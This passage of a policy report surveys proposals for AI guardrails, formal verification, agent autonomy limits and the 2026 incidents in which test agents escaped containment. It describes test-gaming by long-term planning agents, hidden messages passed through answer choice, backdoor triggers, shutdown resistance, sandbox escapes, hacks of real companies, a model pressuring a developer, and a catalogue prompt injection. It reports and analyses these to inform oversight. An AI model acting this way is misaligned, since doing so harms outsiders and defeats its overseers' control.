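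This comparison keeps the guardrail from attributing existing danger to the agent, but it can give odd results. The same limit of 0.5 would allow an action that raised the chance of disaster from 30% to 40%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.44. It would block an action that raised the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, unless the designer had set the method's floor for tiny probabilities above that level. Catching the 40% case would probably require a second limit on the total probability of harm.

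Small risks can also add up. If the limit were 0.1 and the effects of 100 permitted actions added together, the odds of harm could rise by a factor of about 22,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the system's whole period of use, but they leave the question of how to divide it among individual actions to future work. They also assume that blocking an action is the cautious choice, which it may not be if the water company is dealing with a fire.

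### Why the Predictor should have no goals

Bengio's group thinks dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and *affordances*, the actions available to a system. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities. It would also have no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

The main protection against the Predictor developing goals is that developers may score it only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after someone uses its answers. They also can't choose between two finished versions by seeing which did better in use. Later observations may go into the data for a new training run, but only as further evidence to explain. This would be a big change for AI companies, which could no longer prefer a version because users liked its answers more.

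Accurate predictions can still influence the world. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance of a bank failing would keep depositors calm, while publishing 90% would start a run on the bank. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. In the 2026 design, separate software chooses by written rules that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

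Training might still produce a Predictor with hidden goals by accident, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely. To cause a disaster behind a guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many separate answers. They show that, under their assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar training scores, and *C* is the most that training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

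Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. To show how small *R* might be, the paper uses the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that has to fail at 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. If a single blind spot produced all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors had it, the share would be 1%. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't depend on independence, and that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if harmful errors barely affected the training score. So the argument depends on how errors cluster, which is an empirical question. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by training many Predictors and finding dangerous ones, but finding none would not show that it is small.

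The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of more capable agents built on top of the Predictor, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper. LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI.

### What LawZero has built so far

By late 2026 LawZero had published much more theory than evidence. In November its research page listed no test of a trained Scientist AI or of its guardrail. The page did list an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off parts of that activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model to identify the sentence. All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have switched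 off parts of models' internal activity during training and sometimes add noise when they run a finished model, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each. This is a reason to worry about tests of current models, but it is not evidence about whether Scientist AI works.

The techniques for weighing theories also have to work at a larger scale. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried them only in specialised fields, with theories short enough that networks much smaller than the leading models could generate them. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

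LawZero's more modest immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In 2025, LawZero planned to build it by further training an existing leading model to propose explanations. That would be quicker than training a new model from scratch, but the existing model would have learned by imitating people, so the argument about goal-free training would not fully apply to the guardrail. The guardrail would also have to be at least as capable as the system it checks, or that system might find a way around it. Companies using it would therefore need to keep improving it along with their agents.

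### Do tools turn into agents?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't be content with tools. His economic argument is that agents are better at getting things done. A company that removes the human approval step saves time and wages, and in share trading or network defence a person who has to approve every move will often be too late.

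Branwen also argued that agents are better at *thinking*. A system learns more if it can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run, when to look something up and how long to spend on a problem. These are all choices of action, so even someone who only wants good answers has a reason to build an agent.

Bengio and colleagues have a reasonable reply about experiments. Scientist AI could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and people could then carry out the best one. In the water example, it could work out, without being an agent, that sending an engineer with a hand-held gauge would show whether the sensor was faulty. Their design is less successful at avoiding choices about how to think, because the Explainer learns which lines of reasoning to propose. But those choices stay inside the computer, and the Predictor evaluates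 the results.

The more serious problem is that anyone can build an agent around a question-answerer. Bengio and colleagues describe how a programmer could write software that asks the system what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. This works even though the Predictor has no memory or goals, because the software keeps the notes and the programmer supplies the goal. The group admits that asking for plans in this way could bring back the dangers of agents, since keeping power and avoiding shutdown are useful steps towards almost any goal.

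They propose putting the guardrail inside the loop, where it checks each question or answer for danger. The goal would then be in code that people can read, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in billions of weights. This could work well when a company keeps the model on its own computers and controls every request. It would not stop someone who had stolen or legally downloaded the weights from running the loop without the guardrail. The group says that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures.

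Developments since 2016 mostly support Branwen. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot suggested snippets of code when it launched in 2021, and by 2025 it had an "agent mode" that could work through a task and fix its own errors. The models that can complete half of METR's 12-hour tasks do so by using tools in a loop. LawZero itself is now researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI. Working in a loop can also lead to unwanted behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks.

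Developers also train today's models to act as agents, so this evidence doesn't show how a system trained as Bengio's group proposes would behave in the same loop. A better experiment would give one such system the same tasks twice, once as an adviser to people and once in a loop, and compare the work it completed and the harm it caused in each role.

It is also unclear how much people would lose by staying in charge. Anthropic's progress has sped up even though METR found that its researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so AI can evidently do a lot of useful work under human direction. But those assistants can write and run code over many steps, which makes them closer to supervised agents than to systems that only answer questions.

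Branwen's argument is therefore strongest against the hope that tools will win in an open market. A law that applied to every company would remove much of the tools' commercial disadvantage, at least within one country.

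## Proving that a system stays within its limits

A law that allowed only systems with known limits would need a way to establish those limits. A mathematical proof can do this, at least for things that mathematics can describe, but testing can't. Engineers have used such proofs for decades to check chips and critical software, a practice called *formal verification*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers might extend it to advanced AI. The paper's seventeen authors include Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark.

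### The three parts of the framework

The framework puts a checkpoint between an AI system and the world. The system proposes an output, which might be a program, a drug design or a setting for a valve, and nothing happens until the checkpoint approves it. The checkpoint has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of each output.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which results are acceptable.
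- The *verifier* is software that works out whether the output meets the specification in the world that the model describes. If it does, the verifier issues a certificate.

Ideally, the certificate is a proof that the specification holds for every possible input. It can also be an upper limit on the probability of failure, such as one in a million per year. The weakest form that Dalrymple and colleagues accept is an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate as the verifier uses more compute.

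A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even though finding one can be extremely hard. A regulator can therefore accept a proof from a company, or even an AI system, that it doesn't trust. No one has to understand how the AI system works inside, because the verifier needs to check only its outputs. The guardrail in Bengio's Scientist AI relies on a similar idea, and Dalrymple and colleagues count his early work on it as part of the same family of approaches.

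### An illustration: the water tank

This invented example is small enough to prove on paper. A tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at between 0 and 3 litres a minute, and a drain removes 5 litres a minute when it is open. A controller reads the level once a minute and opens the drain for the next minute if the level is 90 litres or more. Otherwise it keeps the drain closed. Those facts are the world model, and the specification is that the level never passes 93 litres.

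To prove this, take any minute that starts with the level at or below 93.

1. If the level is below 90, the drain is closed. At most 3 litres flow in, so the level stays below 93.
2. If the level is between 90 and 93, the drain is open. It removes 5 litres while at most 3 flow in, so the level falls by at least 2.
3. In both cases the minute ends with the level at or below 93, so the same reasoning applies to the next minute, and to every minute after that.

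The proof covers every starting level up to 93 and every pattern of inflow within the range, for as long as the tank exists, which no number of tests could do.

Now suppose someone connects a bigger pipe and the inflow reaches 6 litres a minute. If the level is 89 when the controller reads it, the drain stays closed and the level rises to 95. The drain then opens, but it removes only 5 of the 6 litres arriving each minute. Five minutes later the tank is full and begins to overflow. The world model was wrong about the inflow, but the proof is still valid, because it established only that the level stays at or below 93 if the inflow stays between 0 and 3.

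A more cautious engineer could have assumed an inflow of up to 5 litres. The same reasoning then gives a limit of 95 litres, which is weaker but still safe. If the assumed inflow is 6 litres, no proof exists, because water can arrive faster than it leaves. The engineer would then have learned, before building anything, that the tank needed a bigger drain.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the real system for signs that the model is wrong. In this example, a monitor would detect the level rising by 6 litres in a minute, when the model's maximum is 3, and there would be five minutes left to close the inlet.

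The tank also shows how a verifier can supervise an AI system that nobody understands. Suppose the owner wants an AI to operate the drain more cheaply. The simple rule keeps the tank safe from any starting level at or below 93 litres, so the verifier only has to check that the AI's next action can't take the level above 93. At 89 litres the AI may leave the drain closed, because the level can rise only to 92. At 91 litres, leaving it closed could raise the level to 94, so the simple rule takes over. Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, describes a design of this kind in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its advantage is that the verifier never has to predict the AI's behaviour more than a step or two ahead.

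### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales have different lengths, and a level on one doesn't correspond to the same level on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
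| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models | Rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | Test templates that software fills in at random |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
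| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts humans have audited | The same attacks, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where trouble seems likeliest |
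| 8 | | | The same search, with a known measure of what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The tank had a level 10 proof of a level 3 specification and still overflowed, so a high grade in one column can't make up for a mistake in another. Developers can mix grades within a system, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

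Most of the checks that companies run on frontier models today fall in the lower half of the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on them, besides the difficulty of sampling enough inputs. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone who tampers with a model can plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know it. A system's surroundings may also change in response to it. For example, if human drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way, they may drive more aggressively around them, and a record of a million safe miles would then reflect driving conditions that no longer hold.

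The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that understanding what one builds makes it safer, but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge engineers achieved this with calculations, inspections and generous safety margins.

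### Hardware that checks proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a more ambitious approach, with proofs for both AI software and the machines that run it or that it could misuse. They argue that even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem, so a valid proof is equally reliable no matter who or what wrote it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with neural networks, which are good at discovering how to do a task. AI would then rewrite each discovery as ordinary code and attach a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. Computer scientists call this *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Most of the powerful systems people ended up using would be this kind of code rather than neural networks, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inside of a language model far too messy to verify. They expected this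 to be controversial. The leading products of 2026 are still neural networks, and nobody has turned one into readable code that does the same work.

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a chip in a data centre would check the proof that came with a program and run the program only if the proof was valid. DNA synthesisers and drones would have similar checks. The two authors apply this to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. The terrorists would need to defeat the checks on the design software, the chips running it, the synthesiser and the drones. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their system with drug approval, except that machines would enforce the standards. They also propose rules for changing the rules, such as a voting procedure built into the hardware.

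Software proofs alone would not be enough, since attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. The hardware would also need proofs, along with sensors that erase secret keys when someone tampers with it.

Two problems remain even if all of that works. First, many powerful chips without a proof checker are already in use, and a terrorist could use those. Second, the checker can only enforce a specification that somebody has been able to write. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros. A lock proven to open only for the correct code would have met its specification even though the code was easy to guess.

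Simpler hardware limits look much more achievable. Dalrymple and colleagues mention chips that provably work only in one place, stop after a set time or let an operator slow them down remotely. These limits don't require a definition of harm, and neither do chips that report their use to treaty inspectors.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas in the sources is Safeguarded AI, a British programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, launched it in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to control the risks from other AI agents. One part of the programme would create the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would try the result on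 real problems such as balancing a power grid.

In late 2025, the programme cancelled the £18 million competition for the part of its work that would train AI. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Leading models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. He had also expected to choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the tools, and later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

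The original plan was also meant to persuade the world that powerful AI should reach users only through gatekeepers. In her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA had hoped that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it now says that this hope has proved wrong. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now mainly aims to protect society from AI-assisted attacks by using AI to write better software.

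There were few practical results by late 2026. ARIA had funded 22 theory projects that together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and certificates. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. But the November page for ARIA's programme did not describe any AI system running a real operation under a quantitative guarantee.

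The cybersecurity work should produce clearer evidence. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA has set aside £20 million for teams that build verified security components in eight-week sprints, while an independent team attacks their work. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each building team and £2–3 million for the attackers. In mid-November, ARIA had not announced the winners of the call that closed in July and was reviewing applications to a second, rolling call.

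### What better proof-writing changes

AI has become much better at writing machine-checked proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in one formal library in 2020 and a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. Ammann's plan cites a 2025 paper in *Nature* on olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning.

The main practical limit on formal verification has always been the labor it requires. People have proven the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system core, but only with enormous effort, and the work has historically scaled badly as programs grow. If AI can do most of this work, proofs become practical for much larger programs. Developers may also get better training data. A model trained to pass tests can learn to handle only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

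A better prover would not have protected the tank, because it would have found the same proof faster, using the same wrong figure for inflow. Ammann recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends on the specification and the assumptions, which people still have to check.

Bad specifications may even become easier to exploit. A controller that leaves the drain open all day keeps the level below 93 litres but leaves the owner without water. People therefore have to specify what a system should achieve as well as what it must avoid.

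An untrustworthy AI could also hide a message in its choice among correct answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, picking one of them can convey 10 bits of information, perhaps to another AI. Ammann proposes demanding a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. That would work for some mathematical problems, but most engineering problems have many good solutions. She suggests limiting the AI's choice there, which reduces the risk without removing it.

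### Can anyone model people and biology?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that researchers have no symbolic description of the world good enough to prove things about it. For example, when NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail, but the proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so eliminating every software fault would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

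Biology is much harder to simulate. The most advanced cell simulation Dickson found, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might take years to show its full effects. Much of the necessary data is also missing. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

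Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and possibly more. The tank's model was like this before the pipe changed. It gave a range for the inflow rather than predicting it from minute to minute.

The reply works well when the range is narrow. Designers of a self-driving car can assume that a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and so might be anywhere within 6 metres after two seconds, without modelling what the pedestrian is thinking. But if the AI is giving someone financial or medical advice, the range has to cover everything the person might believe and do in response. A model that allows for all of this can't be used to prove that any advice is safe, so the AI would have to say nothing. One critic asked Ammann how she would construct a sound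 overapproximation of human psychology, and the framework doesn't yet include a good way to do this.

In biology, the two sides are partly discussing different proposals. A reader of Dickson's essay objected that proving a synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. That is right, and Dalrymple and colleagues do propose such a synthesiser. But they also propose an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection to this broader proposal seems correct. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the framework but didn't sign the paper, said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the required biology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

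An older and more general doubt is that a proof based on today's physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel making this point. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are fully reliable in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This answer is convincing for a tank or a chip. The unknowns that matter in practice are things like the bigger pipe, which current physics already explains.

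Another reply is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong in each step, a specification that holds in the model holds in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Suppose the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute. The guaranteed probability is then about 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. Guarantees are therefore much easier to get for short periods, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could shut down safely unless the verifier renews its approval. Someone still has to justify the one-in-a-million figure with evidence from the real world.

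### Harm, neural networks and cost

Even a perfect model needs a specification. "The level stays below 93 litres" is easy to write, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is hard because advice that helps one person may hurt another, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dickson adds that a real photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a rule against false content would miss it. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system may find ways to lower that number without reducing the harm.

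Ammann says the aim is to specify which situations are unacceptable in one setting, which is easier than formalising human values. She and her co-authors also note that most approaches to AI safety need some formal account of what the system should do, and that outsiders can at least read and challenge an explicit one. These are advantages, but a vague target does more damage to a claim of guaranteed safety than to the claims of a company that trains a chatbot on examples of good behaviour, which doesn't usually claim to have guaranteed anything.

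The size of neural networks makes verification more difficult. In one common design, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can avoid checking each combination separately, but a large language model has far more than 300 units. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using simplified descriptions of the networks, dividing the proof among a system's components, or checking only the outputs.

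Ammann's programme is working on another way around the problem, in which AI searches for a quantity that proves the system is stable. In the tank, this could be the number of litres above 90, which falls by at least 2 a minute while the drain is open and so reaches zero within a minute and a half. Such quantities are hard to find for complicated systems but much easier to check. The approach looks promising for networks that control machines, where engineers can say what stability means, but nobody knows of a comparable quantity for a conversation.

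Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor, and people who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need continuous inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues had presented certificates as a way for parties to cooperate with minimal trust, but Ammann's 2026 plan lists the link between a proof and the actual system as an open problem. So Dickson was largely right, and this matters for any treaty that would rely on proofs instead of inspectors.

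The last difficulty is cost. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think verified tools can compete as a substitute for generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost to fall as developers reuse specifications and proof methods for each new system. That is plausible for operating systems, where the desired properties hardly change, but people find new uses for general-purpose models every few months, and each use may need another model of the world. ARIA's retreat from gatekeepers suggests that the commercial problem is at least as hard as the mathematical one.

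### What a regulator could demand today

The best evidence comes from software. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The need for such proofs has become more obvious. On 22 October 2026 governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A regulator could start by requiring proofs for the small components on which the security of everything else depends, since it couldn't reasonably demand one for every website.

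| Domain | What a developer could prove | What would still need other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system cores, encryption libraries and network barriers | That nobody gets access without valid credentials | That people keep their passwords secret and the chips work correctly |
| Translation of old code into a safer language | That the new program behaves like the old one | That the old program did the right thing |
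| Controllers for water systems, vehicles and some medical devices | That the system stays within a safe range under stated conditions | That those conditions hold |
| DNA synthesisers | That the software rejects every sequence on a list | That the list includes the dangerous sequences |
| General-purpose AI agents | That the surrounding software blocks forbidden connections | That what the agent does through permitted connections is safe |

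Software in the first two rows will be ready for such a requirement first, though probably only new or small components to begin with. For physical controllers, the regulator should ask for the assumptions in plain language along with the proof. The tank's owner would have to declare a maximum inflow of 3 litres a minute, install a meter that detects anything higher, and have a backup that works when the inflow exceeds that maximum. The owner would also have to have the proof rechecked after changing the pipe. An independent laboratory could run the proof checker and confirm that the installed software is the version in the proof. All of this could go into a licence application alongside test results.

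No developer could prove that a general-purpose model is harmless, so requiring such a proof would amount to a ban. *A Narrow Path* would accept a ban on unbounded systems. A regulator that wanted to keep general-purpose models on the market could still require proofs about the software that confines them. Before OpenAI's agents escaped containment in July, nobody could have proven what they would try to do. Verified containment software might have stopped them, provided that the weakness was in the code and not in a misconfigured setting.

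## Limits on what autonomous agents may do

A regulator can limit what a general-purpose agent has the opportunity to do, even if nobody can prove how the agent will behave. Some proposals would forbid the most autonomous agents. Others would allow agents but limit their money, their network access and what they can do without approval.

### Levels of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of a program's operation the model controls. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked seventeen months later. The last column of the table below illustrates each level with an airline's complaints desk.

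| Level | What the model controls | What people control | At the complaints desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Everything | Summarises a complaint for a clerk |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path | Sends the complaint to refunds or to baggage |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions the program carries out | Fills in the refund form |
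| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and when to stop | Which functions exist | Checks the booking, pays the refund and closes the case |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing | Writes and runs its own program for an unusual complaint |

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that development should stop before the last level of autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can build in limits, such as blocking messages to third parties. An agent that writes its own code can do things its developers did not foresee, which may include overriding their controls.

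The group reached this conclusion by reviewing products, surveys and earlier research, and assessing how autonomy affects fourteen values, such as privacy and safety. It argues from foreseeable harms and did not measure how often agents cause them. The group finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but it also says that agents become more helpful at each higher level of autonomy.

The levels also don't measure how much damage an agent could do. A router that decides whether to launch a missile is on the second level, while an agent that writes code to sort holiday photos on a disconnected computer is on the fifth. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 a computer error showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and that people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for requiring human approval of irreversible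 actions, but a weaker one against letting agents write code.

It is also unclear which existing products the group would forbid. The scale's top level includes any agent that writes and runs code, which would cover programming assistants such as Copilot in its agent mode. Elsewhere, the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an assistant confined to one project folder might be acceptable. The second definition is more practical, but it makes an agent's level depend on whether the constraints hold.

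Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, likewise proposes regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate. He thinks compute limits can mislead regulators when agents reason and plan during inference, because the amount of computation varies greatly between models and is hard to measure in FLOP.

### Agents that plan over long periods

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, are most concerned about *long-term planning agents*. They argue that these agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones probably won't reveal this.

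An invented example shows why it matters how far ahead an agent plans. A company builds an agent to maximise the company's profit over ten years and tests it for two weeks. Fraud would add £1 million a week to that profit. If the agent commits fraud during the test, it adds £2 million before the company shuts it down. If it waits until the test is over, fraud could add more than £500 million, or about £52 million if the company caught it after a year. The agent therefore does best by behaving well during the test. An agent that counted only the current day's profit would have no reason to wait, so the test would be much more likely to expose it.

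Testers could offer the agent an opportunity too good to miss, such as control of the company's bank account. But a capable agent might recognise a fake account, and a real one would put the company's money at risk. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) describes the same dilemma, in which testers may have to give a system the chance to escape human control to find out whether it would try.

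Cohen's group therefore wants governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. It also proposes mandatory reporting to help prevent unlawful development. The reports would have to cover these resources as well as finished agents, since a company that builds an agent illegally is unlikely to report it. For example, a regulator might ask about powerful models and software that could turn them into planners.

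A law would need to set limits on how capable an agent can be and how far ahead it can plan. METR's 12-hour figure doesn't provide these limits, because it measures how long a task would take a person. An agent might finish the same task in twenty minutes and give no weight to anything that happens afterwards. It is also unclear how far ahead today's agents plan, so the proposal may not cover them yet.

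### Bounds for everyday agents

For agents that remain legal, Mitchell's group recommends clear boundaries and reliable ways for people to override them. To see what this could mean in practice, suppose a school lets an agent order food for its kitchen under these rules:

- The agent may read the stock list, search the catalogues of three suppliers and place orders. It can't write code, copy itself or change its own permissions.
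- It may spend £500 a week, and each session ends after 30 minutes.
- The kitchen manager must approve any order that costs more than £200 or that the school can't cancel.
- The agent's computer can connect only to the school's stock list and the three suppliers.
- The manager has a switch that blocks the agent's payment card and logins, ends its current session and cancels any scheduled ones.

Suppose a criminal hides text in a supplier's catalogue telling the agent to send £5,000 to a stranger. The attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instruction, because the agent has no function for sending money, it can't connect to the stranger's bank, and the amount is ten times its weekly limit.

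The limits also have to work together. The agent could avoid the approval rule by splitting a £900 order into five orders of £180, but the weekly limit would block the third one. A dishonest supplier could still overcharge the school by small amounts, but even if nobody noticed, the school could lose at most £500 a week, or £26,000 a year. The rules cap the loss without anyone having to predict what the model will do.

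Limits on an agent work only if ordinary software outside the model enforces them. The model may not follow an instruction like "never spend more than £500", whereas a payment card with a £500 limit will decline any purchase that exceeds it, whatever the model does. For the same reason, the agent must not be able to disable its shutdown switch, particularly since some models have resisted shutdown in experiments.

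Human approval is harder to get right. If an agent asks 200 questions a day and each takes a minute to consider properly, the manager will either spend more than three hours on them or start clicking "yes" without reading. So it makes sense to reserve approval for large or irreversible steps. But many ordinary actions are irreversible, such as the school sending an email that reveals a pupil's allergies.

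Other people also need to know who is responsible for an agent. Tech Policy Press reports that Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues have proposed giving agents IDs before deployment. If a school's agent ordered the same apples fifty times, the supplier could use the ID to find out which school to call.

The school's agent is easy to restrict because its job is narrow. An agent that maintains a company's software has to write code, install other people's programs and connect to many outside services. Limits loose enough to allow that work would also leave it many ways to cause harm.

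### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Several companies learned in 2026 that their own limits on agents had failed. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. They also hacked other companies. OpenAI has since said that it aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

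InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies. The earliest cases dated from April. A testing partner had accidentally left its test environment connected to the internet. In one case, harmful software reached 15 outside systems.

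Three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, but this rate doesn't measure how often Claude would break into a company if it could, because many of the runs may have had no way to reach the internet.

Other cases followed:

- Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company in a test, and it broke into a real company whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity abilities, as Karadeglija (2026), in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, reports.
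- Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of its test environment and copied answers from a public website.
- During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model tried to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code. The developer refused.

The known damage was limited, but a researcher at the security company SentinelOne told The Next Web that there may be victims nobody knows about (*AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches*, 2026).

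These cases are mixed evidence on whether agents can be tested safely. The tests exposed dangerous behaviour, so the models were not hiding it as well as Cohen's group fears future agents could. But the tests also harmed outsiders, which is the other half of the dilemma.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for international oversight of AI models capable of cyberattacks, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. By 19 October the published list had 499 signatures. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three recommendations in the open letter:

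- Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should immediately adopt highly reliable containment, and should "initially default to air gapping", which means disconnecting the models from outside networks.
- An international body should set standards for alignment and for containment that allows more outside access. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

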